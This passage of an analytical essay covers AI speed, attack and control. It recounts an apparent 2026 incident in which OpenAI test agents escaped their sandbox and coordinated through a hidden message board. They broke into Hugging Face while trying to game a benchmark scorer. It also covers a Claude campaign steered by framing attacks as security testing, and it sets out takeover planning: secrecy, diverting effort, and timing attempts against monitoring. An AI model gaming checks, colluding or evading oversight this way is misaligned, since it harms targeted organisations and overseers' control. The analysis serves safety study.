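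Five seconds is too short for a person to work out why a market is falling, but it would give a mind running at 1,000 times human speed the equivalent of 83 minutes to think. A committee advising the regulators thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The SEC soon approved five-minute pauses for individual shares after any 10% move within five minutes. These longer pauses give people time to check whether their data are correct and decide whether to go on trading.

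A trading pause slows everyone down, but a machine has to start it. The E-Mini's price fell 1.7% in the 15 seconds before its pause, which was too little time for a committee to meet and stop the fall. The machine has to be fast, but it doesn't have to be intelligent because it only compares a few numbers.

Pre-trade limits also need a fast machine, but they don't require the whole market to stop. Under an SEC rule adopted in 2010, a broker must have controls that block mistaken orders, and orders that would take it past a set financial limit, before they reach an exchange. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where its unwanted shares were piling up, but nothing enforced it. The firm built up $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes, or about $2.5 million a second. At that average rate, an automatic limit would have stopped the trading within about a second.

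### Making small leads worthless

Circuit breakers and limits can contain an accident, but they do little about everyday races. Exchanges could reduce those races with a deliberate delay, often called a speed bump. Delaying every message by the same amount wouldn't help in the simple example, because the messages would still arrive in the same order. In 2016, the Chicago Stock Exchange instead proposed delaying orders that accept existing offers. If exchange B did this, its dealers would have time to cancel their £10.00 offers before anyone could buy, though they would still need computers fast enough to cancel within the delay. A dealer could also advertise an attractive price and withdraw it whenever someone tried to accept, which would be unfair to ordinary buyers.

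Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim had proposed a more thorough solution in 2015, the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and then settles them all at one price. A lead of ten microseconds helps only if the news arrives in the last ten microseconds of the interval, which happens about one time in 10,000. Otherwise the rival buyers bid against one another in the same auction, so the price at B rises towards £10.05 and most of the gain goes to the dealer.

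Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would reduce investors' cost of trading, measured by the gap between buying and selling prices, by 17%. The firms that win the races have a strong incentive to oppose the change. Batch auctions would make machines of slightly different speeds nearly equal and give an advantage to whoever had the better estimate of the right price. People still couldn't compete with machines, because a tenth of a second between auctions is only half a human reaction time.

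### When nobody can call a pause

An exchange can halt its own trading because every order placed there goes through its computers, but a pause is useful only if it covers everyone who could otherwise keep trading. The same American shares trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, so a halt at one leaves the rest open. In the flash crash, the pause in E-Mini trading did not prevent the chaos in individual shares, and the separate pauses at trading firms made it worse by removing buyers.

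A pause also needs a suitable trigger. The market-wide circuit breakers in place in May 2010 never took effect because prices did not fall far enough. A planner that knew the thresholds could try to stay just below them, and a fast one would have plenty of time to study the rules. Lower thresholds would catch more of this but also interrupt more honest trading.

Outside markets, there is often no central computer that everyone has to use. An intruder in a computer network, such as the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, does not submit each step to an exchange for approval. Defenders can disconnect their own machines, but only after they notice the attack, and a hospital or power company may not be able to switch everything off while it investigates. Exchanges could also cancel the worst trades of the flash crash the same day, whereas victims of data theft cannot undo the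 theft, because the thief keeps the copy.

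## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had asked them to. Hundreds of agents worked together for several days without sleep against a real company with its own defences, so the case is unusually good evidence of how fast, tireless attackers behave. But the agents were almost certainly far less than 1,000 times faster than people, and much of their strength came from how many of them there were.

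The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking exercises. Each one requires an agent to use a particular flaw in a program to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see how capable its models were. OpenAI intended the test environment to isolate the agents from one another and from the open internet. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

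Some of the exercises were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed with one another were among those 198. An agent with an impossible exercise and days of computing time left had good reason to look for another way to pass.

### From a message board to an intrusion

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July.

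They found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave messages for one another in a system that supplied them with software packages. These agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The table combines this account with OpenAI's timeline.

| Date (UTC) | The agents | The companies |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Scan OpenAI's research network | OpenAI's on-call staff investigate an alert and let the test continue |
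| 4–6 July | Overload the software system | OpenAI finds that agents have administrator access and rebuilds the system |
| 8 July | Reach the internet and start the main message board | |
| 10 July, 09:41 | Share working Hugging Face credentials that they found online | |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Get a Hugging Face server to reveal internal data | |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Run their first command on Hugging Face's systems | |
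| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many stop at once, including all 11 main coordinators | |
| 13 July | Lose access | Hugging Face locks out those still running |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | Take over part of OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI receives an alert at 12:03 and starts stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
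| 26 August | | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

Once they could run commands in one place, the agents took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access to several clusters of Hugging Face's machines. They downloaded four private code repositories and took keys and passwords for many internal services. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no sign of tampering with its public models or datasets.

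### What the agents wanted

Hugging Face's engineers concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's answers, according to a summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Their explanation is better supported, because they could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the motive from logs. On either account, the agents were cheating on a test and were not particularly trying to harm the company. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", Fortune (2026) reports.

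The attack was unnecessary. Within hours of starting the message board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any exercise, and submitting that flag would have earned full marks. But they had read the research paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its flag. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version did not have, and broke into Hugging Face in search of clues.

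More thinking time would probably not have corrected this mistake, because the answer depended on how OpenAI had set up the test. Extra copies didn't correct it either, because they had the same paper and the same habits of thought, and they warned newcomers about the imaginary check. A group of human hackers might have included someone willing to submit a flag and see what happened.

By 13 July the agents still had no general way to get a false solution past the scorer they imagined, and they had found nothing at Hugging Face that would help. One of the main coordinators seemed to lose interest. According to its reasoning, it had hoped that the company's machines might also run the exercises, although it recognised that this was unlikely.

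### Speed, stamina, numbers and teamwork

None of the reports measures how fast a single agent thought. The transcripts did not record when each action happened, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, but a model writing at 71 tokens a second, the rate measured for GPT-6 Astra, produces about six million a day. Several days at ordinary model speed would be enough to produce transcripts that long.

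Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions, or an average of one every 11 seconds, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Fifty people could match that rate if each acted about once every nine minutes. The true rate was higher because the company could not recover every action, but the count is not evidence that any one agent was extraordinarily fast.

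The main chain of events wasn't too fast for humans either. After the first leak of internal data, hundreds of agents took another eleven and a half hours to run a command on Hugging Face's systems. CrowdStrike, a security company, found that criminal intruders in 2024 took an average of 48 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to another. A skilled human team could probably have carried out the same intrusion, though perhaps over weeks, so the attack probably fails the staffing test.

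The agents' ability to work continuously made a clearer difference. They broke in on a Saturday and kept going through Sunday. Hugging Face wrote the following Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends.

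The work could continue after the agents doing it had stopped. The agent that started the message board and a newcomer with a much larger computing budget were assigned the same exercise, so the first agent sent the newcomer its notes and let it take over. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to OpenAI's software system. People also hand over work, but their successors can seldom understand a few compressed notes immediately.

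Because the group was made up of many copies, it had many chances to find something useful. One agent found the Hugging Face credentials and later a way to make a server reveal data, and another was the first to run a command. Hundreds of others then stopped their own work and built on these discoveries. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% soon joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but wanted to help their "peers".

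By coordinating, the agents did some things that one agent could not have done alone. Submitting an answer ended an agent's run, so the agent could never see how the scorer handled its answer. Some agents left behind small programs that would report to the message board when the scorer read their answers. Others risked failing their own exercises to run experiments for the group. A single agent, however fast, could not have replaced these copies by doing their tasks in turn, because each experiment might have ended its run.

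The agents also invented mailboxes, rules for reserving shared equipment and a system of digital signatures. One coordinator issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. But the agents also overwrote one another's files, set off false alarms and accidentally impersonated one another. One announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when nobody replied. Wijk and colleagues say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

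### How people noticed and stopped it

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, so its staff were not simply too slow. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that agents were using the software system as a message board, but decided that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, they found a much more serious compromise and had a rebuilt system running within hours, but the leaders responsible for security did not understand what the message board meant. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents built a new board the next day.

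A slower attacker would have benefited from the same misjudgements. Speed mattered more afterwards, when the agents had 11 days between starting the new board and the alert of 19 July. At 1,000 times human speed, those 11 days would be equivalent to 30 years of human thinking. Even the five and a half hours between that alert and the first attempts to stop the tests would be equivalent to over seven months.

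OpenAI discovered its role in the intrusion when it asked for some stolen credentials to be revoked and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). Until then, the two companies had been investigating the same incident separately.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion from a pattern in its security signals, which a language model had sorted. The company then cut off the attacking agents and used other AI agents to analyse the recovered actions in hours instead of the usual days. Some of the attacking agents misinterpreted the cutoff. One concluded that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

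Many of the agents had stopped about a day and a half before the lockout, so the lockout was not the main reason the attack faded. The investigators do not know why the agents stopped, but they suspect that some outside process shut them down, since so many stopped at the same moment. If the agents had kept running, Hugging Face might have faced a much larger group on Monday, so the outcome is weak evidence of how well its defences would have held.

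OpenAI says its new monitoring system, which examines the agents' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The company made this claim with hindsight, and the system still depends on people responding correctly. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. Together these steps could take an hour, which is a long time for a fast mind. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody responds, much like an exchange's automatic trading pause.

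Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack, too little time to read the transcripts themselves. They gave much of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, using about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided. The copies produced over a thousand pages of analysis, but they overlooked data and sometimes accepted the attackers' excuses. The investigators therefore warn that their account probably contains errors they have not caught.

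### An espionage campaign directed by people

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an earlier case in which people chose the targets. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and believes is sponsored by the Chinese state, used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. The operators got Claude to take part by presenting the attacks as legitimate security testing.

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. At its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second. But it overstated its results, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as secret, so the operators had to check its findings.

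If people still do 10% to 20% of the work at their usual pace, even an infinitely fast AI can make the whole operation only five to ten times as fast. This calculation is rough, because a share of the work is not the same as a share of the time, but it suggests why removing people altogether could matter more than making the AI even faster. The agents at Hugging Face moved from one system to the next without waiting for human approval, but they also had nobody to tell them that the whole project was pointless.

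The figures come from Anthropic, which published few technical details that outsiders could use to check them. The company took about ten days to map the campaign and banned accounts as it found them.

### A simulated network without defenders

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has measured how reliably a model can complete a long attack on a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, and the institute estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten runs. By May, a newer version had succeeded in six of ten.

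Six successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Later models have probably improved. The simulation also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, which made it easier in that important respect than attacking a well-defended company.

That difference affects how much extra copies help. If each attempt has a 60% chance of success, at least one of four independent copies would almost certainly succeed. On a real network, however, the first failed attempt might alert the defenders and make the other three much harder. Attackers can avoid this by trying many companies, which works for a thief who will take anyone's data but not for someone who needs to break into a particular system.

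### Whether speed favours attack or defence

*When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, from the security group SANS ISC, argues that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new but its methods were not. It recommends familiar defences, such as limiting what each account can do and watching for accounts "behaving like a very fast, very tireless human". This is good advice against the agents of July 2026, but it would be less useful if the defender had to wait for a person to act on every warning.

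Attack and defence both require a lot of thinking, which AI can speed up. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in software and repaired 43 of them, taking 45 minutes on average to produce a repair. But a repair protects a company only after someone installs it. The telecoms company Verizon found in its 2024 report on data breaches that, once repairs were available, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were known to be using.

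Most of that delay is waiting time. Staff have to find the affected machines, test the repair and choose a time when an interruption will do little harm, while an attacker usually doesn't care if something breaks.

Suppose an attacker and a defender learn of a flaw on the same day. The attacker needs ten days of thinking to exploit it, with no waiting. The defender needs two days of thinking to write a fix and five days of waiting to install it.

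| Speed of thinking | Attack ready after | Repair installed after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at human speed | 10 days | 7 days | Protected, with 3 days to spare |
| Only the attacker 1,000 times faster | 14 minutes | 7 days | Exposed for 7 days |
| Both 1,000 times faster | 14 minutes | 5 days and 3 minutes | Exposed for 5 days |
| Both 1,000 times faster, waiting cut to 10 minutes | 14 minutes | 13 minutes | Protected, with about a minute to spare |

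Giving both sides the same speed can therefore hurt the defender. At human speed, the company was safe because attackers also needed time to think. Once that delay disappears, the defender also has to cut its waiting time, which it could do by allowing repairs to be installed automatically but not by adding analysts.

Defenders have the advantage if they find flaws first. A software company can search its own code before release, with full access to the design and as many copies of an AI as it can afford, and fix flaws before attackers can exploit them. If both sides have equally good AI, thorough searching could eventually leave few flaws for attackers to find. OpenAI now plans to have its own models attack its research systems continually, because ordinary changes by staff can reopen security gaps.

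In July, the agents also used real passwords and access keys that people had left exposed online, so better code would not have prevented everything that happened. Software can find and cancel exposed passwords and keys within seconds, without waiting for a new version of any program. If several independent barriers protect a system, one leaked key should not be enough to reach everything behind them.

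Defenders may also have trouble getting the AI they need. When Hugging Face asked commercial models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines. OpenAI, however, had turned off the safeguards that would probably have blocked many of its agents' actions. AI companies could reduce this disadvantage for defenders by approving trusted ones in advance.

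For now, speed probably favours attackers against organisations that install fixes slowly and rely on people to answer alarms. Organisations that can search their own software for flaws and respond automatically are in a much better position. But automatic responses will sometimes lock out honest users, and an attacker who learns what triggers a lockout can use it to shut down the service.

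## Seizing power with human-level copies, and whether success can be guaranteed

Hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face just to pass a test. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asks what hundreds of millions of AI systems could do if their goal were to take power. He thinks they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, even if no copy were cleverer than a capable person.

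Karnofsky sets aside why AI systems would want this. He assumes that people keep building systems with human-like skill at research and planning, and that these systems cooperate against humanity. Much of the wider debate about AI risk is over the second assumption. But the thought experiment also assumes a hostile planner, so the question here is whether the plan would work.

### How many copies the training hardware could run

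Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so once training ends, the same computers can run a great many copies. Karnofsky calculates how many from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computing power needed for human-level AI, partly by comparison with the brain.

10^30 operations to train / 10^14 operations per second to run = 10^16 seconds

10^16 seconds = about 317 million years

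The computing power used to create the first human-level AI could therefore run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population.

The number of copies that could work at once depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, the company could run 317 million copies. If it took three months, the company must have had four times as much hardware, enough to run almost 1.3 billion. The company could also run fewer copies at a higher speed. If faster thinking required no extra computation per thought, the hardware that runs 317 million copies at human speed could run 317,000 at 1,000 times human speed.

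These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. Her estimate would allow only about 32 million copies. But he points out that using her central estimates for both training and running would give more copies than his own figure, because training would also have needed much more computing power. Running 317 million copies would also take an enormous amount of hardware by present standards, fully occupying about 32 million H100 chips, three times as many as NormalCorp has in Greenblatt and Lifland's comparison.

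Karnofsky expects the number to grow quickly from there. The copies could earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run on less computing, until there were billions of them with an economy at least as large as the human one. Earning the money may be hard, because wages for programmers and analysts would fall sharply if 300 million more of them started work. But each copy might still earn more than its computing cost, which would be enough to keep adding copies.

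### From a workforce to an army

In Karnofsky's main scenario, people create most of the copies themselves because the copies are profitable. The copies behave well nearly all the time while they wait for a chance to act together. Most of their servers are in a few places that people could attack or switch off, so they need what he calls a headquarters, meaning property where they can run servers and build equipment without interference.

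| Step | How it might happen | What it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply | Companies run more copies for profit | Numbers, and chips that people make |
| Raise money | Trading, inventions, ordinary paid work | Numbers, with some help from speed |
| Recruit people | Promises, deception, threats | Secrecy, and time for people to decide |
| Get a headquarters | Allies rent property and servers, or copies misuse a company's own | Secrecy and physical means |
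| Gather force | Hidden control of robots, computers and weapons | Physical means, numbers and secrecy |
| Attack | Copies everywhere act at once | Numbers and speed |

Speed would help most during the attack. In the first hour, each mind running at 1,000 times human speed could do 42 days' worth of thinking, while governments were still arranging a meeting. Before the attack, the copies would spend much of their time waiting for people to make decisions and for factories to deliver equipment.

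They could also work for themselves while appearing to work for a company. If 317 million copies diverted 1% of their effort, they would have the equivalent of more than three million full-time staff, and a loss that small could be hard to notice.

Secrecy is the weakest part of the plan because it has to last through several other steps. If 300 million copies behaved like separate people, each with a one-in-a-million chance of giving the plot away in a year, about 300 would do so. But copies of one mind may all keep the secret, and most would not need to know the plan in advance. They might join as readily as the agents at Hugging Face did.

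The similarity of the copies also helps defenders, who can test one copy thousands of times and apply much of what they learn to the others. A human conspiracy doesn't have this weakness, since questioning one member reveals little about whether another would talk.

Karnofsky also thinks that a world in which people deliberately run very few human-level systems could be more dangerous in some ways, because a single escaped AI would have little competition for computing power. He quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". If an escaped copy could double its numbers every month, it would have a billion copies after 30 months. But at ten copies per chip, they would need to rent 100 million chips, and somebody would surely look into who was renting them, though a much smaller group might go unnoticed.

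The most important objection is that other AI systems would help to defend humanity. Karnofsky replies that this wouldn't help if AI systems preferred to cooperate with one another. That is true, but the whole argument depends on that assumption. If half the copies stayed loyal to the people using them, the attackers would face an equal number of equally fast opponents, as well as armies, police and people with the legal right to switch off the attackers' servers.

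### What the conquistadors had instead of speed

Small groups have sometimes defeated much larger ones. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Spanish conquistadors as an example of how a relatively small advantage in technology and planning can lead to domination. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo examines this case in detail in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*.

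Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer the Aztec empire of several million people. He took its emperor hostage and tried to rule through him, but in 1520 the inhabitants of the capital, Tenochtitlan, rebelled and drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. The nearby city of Tlaxcala sheltered him. He returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so Spaniards made up only about 1% of the army that captured the capital.

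Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he entered Inca territory in 1532, during an epidemic and a civil war. He promised the emperor a peaceful meeting, ambushed him when he arrived, and then ruled through him. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers when he attacked ports around the Indian Ocean, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo says that Afonso had completed his plan to control the region's trade by 1513. This overstates his success, because his attack on Aden, at the entrance to the Red Sea, failed that year.

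None of these men thought faster than their opponents. Kokotajlo credits their success to somewhat better technology and to skill in strategy and diplomacy, which he thinks came from experience. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, for instance, and Pizarro could copy what had worked for Cortés. A fast mind could study every conquest in history within days, but reading about negotiations would not give it the experience of conducting them.

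A commenter on the essay argues that disease explains far more. Smallpox killed a large part of the population in both empires and left their leadership in chaos, while Europeans did not conquer most of Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo at first conceded that a small force might need a period of disruption to succeed, but he withdrew the concession after reading three long histories of the subject. Afonso's campaigns give Kokotajlo some support, since disease did not help the Portuguese in them, but Afonso was seizing ports rather than whole empires.

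Local allies may matter even more than disease. The historian Matthew Restall regards the Spanish conquest as in many respects a civil war between native peoples, according to Publishers Weekly's review of his book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*. In a later book, Restall calls Cortés "a mediocre captain" who was incredibly lucky, HistoryNet reports. Steel swords also helped, and a reviewer in Times Higher Education's *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* thinks Restall makes too little of Spanish weapons in general.

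The cases are also all successes. Kokotajlo argues that he did not choose them unfairly, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell. But smaller expeditions often failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, led about 300 men inland from the coast of Florida in 1528, and only four survived.

The conquistadors are therefore good evidence that a tiny group can win if it finds a divided society and recruits most of its army there. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might look similar, with one group of people following AI advisers, defeating another group, and later discovering that the advisers were in charge. That would take no robots and hardly any new technology, but it would take a great deal of persuasion, and people would have to keep obeying the advisers after discovering this.

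### Half of coups succeed

Military coups are a better source of numbers, since there have been hundreds of them. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 attempts in 94 countries, and 227 of the attempts (49.7%) succeeded. They define a coup attempt as an illegal and open attempt by the military or other members of the state's elite to remove the country's leader, and they count it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

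This success rate leaves out every plan that never became an open attempt. Powell and Thyne exclude plots and rumours because they are hard to verify and governments sometimes invent them to justify repression. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which covers 1945 to early 2026, includes conspiracies.

| Outcome | Number | Share of all 1,161 |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | 472 | 41% |
| Attempted but failed | 408 | 35% |
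| Conspiracy only | 281 | 24% |

Even 41% probably overstates how often plots succeed, because nobody can count the plots that stayed secret and came to nothing, and because plotters tend to act only when they like their chances. Coups may have become more successful, though. Powell and Thyne found that 12 of the 18 attempts from 2003 to 2010 succeeded, but with so few cases the true rate could still have been one half.

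An AI would start from a much worse position than these plotters, who were mostly officers with soldiers or ministers with legal authority. Even plotters with these advantages can fail. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, failed in 1962 because he could not win over enough of the army. Plotters in the Soviet Union removed Mikhail Gorbachev from power for three days in 1991, then lost control. Foreign intervention can also defeat a coup. In late 2025 soldiers took power in Guinea-Bissau and Madagascar, but a coup in Benin failed after regional forces and the Nigerian Air Force intervened, ADF Magazine reports.

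Speed could be valuable during a coup, when commanders decide within hours which side to join. In six hours, a mind running at 1,000 times human speed could spend the equivalent of 250 days planning its messages to them. But the commanders would still be waiting to see what other commanders did. And Powell and Thyne record a coup as successful if the plotters hold one capital for a week, which is very far from controlling the world.

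### Cats, emus and castaways

In a 2016 talk criticising Bostrom, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gives examples where intelligence does not bring control. Stephen Hawking, who was paralysed, could not have persuaded his cat to get into a carrier, however well he understood cats. Einstein could have tried force, but Cegłowski thinks the cat might have resisted him successfully. When Australia sent soldiers with machine guns to kill emus in the 1930s, the birds scattered and the soldiers gave up.

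The Hawking example makes a fair point about speed, since a thousand years of thought would have helped him understand the cat better but given him no way to lift it. But people take unwilling cats to the vet every day, using food, gloves and help from somebody stronger. The emus' victory was also temporary. Australia later paid hunters a bounty, which they claimed for more than 57,000 emus in six months of 1934. In both cases people could try again with another method, and the animals could not stop them.

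Cegłowski's best example comes from *Gilligan's Island*, an American television comedy about castaways who never manage to build a boat, even though one of them is a brilliant professor. Cegłowski adds that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on an island, would need centuries to start making chips again, because making them takes a whole civilisation. An AI that could buy things over the internet would not be stranded in this way, but it would still depend on people to run power stations and chip factories. It could not safely get rid of those people until it had robots that could do all that work.

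He also mentions a brilliant roommate who did little but smoke cannabis and play computer games. This example is a reason to doubt that every intelligent machine would want power, but it doesn't suggest that a machine that wanted power would fail to get it.

### Twenty steps

Suppose a takeover plan has 20 steps, all of them necessary, and each has a 95% chance of success. If the steps succeed or fail independently:

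chance that the whole plan succeeds = 0.95^20 = 36%

The planner would have to raise each step's chance of success to about 99.95% for the whole plan to have a 99% chance, which is still not a guarantee.

The outlook improves greatly if the planner can try a failed step once more without anyone noticing. A step now fails only if both attempts do:

chance that one step succeeds = 1 − 0.05 × 0.05 = 99.75%

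chance that the whole plan succeeds = 0.9975^20 = 95%

Speed could help an intruder a lot, since it might find out why a command failed and try another before anyone checks the logs. Replacing a human ally who backed out would take it much longer, because it would have to find someone else and win their trust.

A single retry helps this much only if defenders miss the first failure. The table assumes that the plan ends if they notice it.

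| Chance that defenders notice a failed step | Chance that the whole plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| 0% | 95% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 50% | 59% |
| 100% | 36% |

Defenders may also make a plan less likely to succeed without stopping it. Suppose the planner has ten steps left, each with a 95% chance of success, which gives it a 60% chance of finishing. If it then makes a mistake that leads people to tighten security everywhere, and the chance of success at each step falls to 80%, its chance of finishing drops to 11%. A natural obstacle, such as a faulty machine, does not become harder to overcome because someone has tried.

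It is also a large assumption that the steps are independent. If all 20 depend on the same fact, such as whether a company monitors its servers, they may all succeed or fail together. The plan's chance of success could then be as high as 95%, but retries would be almost useless because a second attempt would fail for the same reason as the first. Copies are especially likely to repeat a mistake, as the agents at Hugging Face did.

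People who worry about AI takeover often object to this way of calculating, because a critic can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps, including many things that people do regularly. Real planners also look for alternatives. With three independent routes to power, each 36% likely to work, the chance that at least one works is 74%. Karnofsky argues this way, since the AI systems he describes can combine several ways of getting money, property and allies. But if all the routes depend on secrecy, discovery on one could close the others.

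A planner could also try to become so strong that mistakes no longer matter. An adult can be almost certain of taking a toy from a toddler without planning every movement. Karnofsky's copies would wait for roughly that kind of advantage before attacking. The final battle could then be very one-sided, but the copies would first have to become that strong without anyone stopping them, which would take many uncertain steps.

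### Facts that thinking cannot supply

Like the pinball player, a planner that lacks information can't get it by thinking more. A fast mind with a copy of a program could study the code until it found a flaw, but it couldn't work out by thought alone whether a particular power station has a backup generator that nobody has mentioned online.

The planner could send someone to look, but this might alert the guards. Other facts do not exist yet. A general may not know how she will respond to a coup until it begins, and her decision may depend on what others do, which nobody can forecast reliably far ahead.

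A better use of thinking time is to find a plan that works whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. If the planner doesn't know whether there is a backup generator, it can prepare for both cases. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten unknown yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations, 20 produce about a million and 30 about a billion. Suppose each combination takes an hour of thought.

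| Unknown facts | Time needed at human speed | Time needed at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 weeks | 1 hour |
| 20 | 120 years | 6 weeks |
| 30 | 122,000 years | 122 years |

The fast mind can cope with about ten more unknown facts than a person can in the same time. In practice it would do better, because one response often covers many combinations. But the method covers only the possibilities the planner has thought of, and it works only if a suitable response exists. If the general's support is essential and she refuses, having foreseen her refusal does not solve the problem.

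A mind of human quality, however fast, seems unable to guarantee that it could seize power. It would need to know too much about people who can hide their intentions, change their minds and use AI of their own. This offers little reassurance, because everyone who has seized power so far did so without a guarantee.

### Trying without a guarantee

A planner who cares only about expected results should try to take power when trying is worth more than the best alternative. If p is the chance of success:

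p × value of success + (1 − p) × value of failure > value of waiting or cooperating

Suppose success is worth 100 to the planner and failure is worth nothing. If cooperating with people is worth 40, the planner should try to seize power only when its chance of success is above 40%. If cooperation is worth 90, the chance has to be above 90%. But if it expects people to shut it down soon, and not trying is therefore worth only 5, a 6% chance is enough. People can therefore prevent an attempt by making cooperation more attractive, even when they cannot make an attempt impossible.

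This has a limit, because as p approaches 100%, people would have to offer almost everything the planner could get by force. Karnofsky would like humans and AI systems to reach a compromise that respects any rights the AI systems have, but he does not expect one if the AI systems could simply win.

Waiting is often better than either trying now or giving up. Suppose a planner has a 36% chance today and would have an 80% chance in two years. If it faces a 20% risk each year that people will discover or replace it, then waiting gives:

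0.8 × 0.8 × 80% = 51%

This is better than 36%, so it waits. If the yearly risk is 40%, waiting gives only a 29% chance of success, so it should act now. Close monitoring and frequent replacement could therefore push a hostile system into acting early, while it is still likely to fail.

The planner's attitude to risk also matters. A cautious planner might refuse to act if its chance of success were below 99%, while one that valued success enormously and cared little about failure might accept a chance of one in a million. The coup figures suggest that people who want power badly enough will often act at roughly even odds, even though failure can mean prison or death.

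### Would early failures warn people?

One critic of takeover stories finds hope in how hard a takeover would be. If many AI systems were hostile, the first to attack would probably be one that had badly overestimated its chances. Its public failure would frighten people into taking strict precautions before a more capable system was ready.

The critic illustrates this with a simple simulation in which a thousand hostile systems each estimate how many years they need to prepare. The correct answer is ten, and their estimates average ten, with a standard deviation of two. Most would wait about long enough, but the most overconfident system attacks first, usually after three or four years. Even with only ten systems, the first attack nearly always comes too early. The number of systems has to fall to three before there is a reasonable chance that the first attack comes on time.

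These results depend on the systems making independent mistakes. A thousand copies of one mind would probably make similar estimates, so they would behave more like a single plotter than a thousand. In that case there might be no early failure to learn from. The argument works better for a world with many AI systems from different companies.

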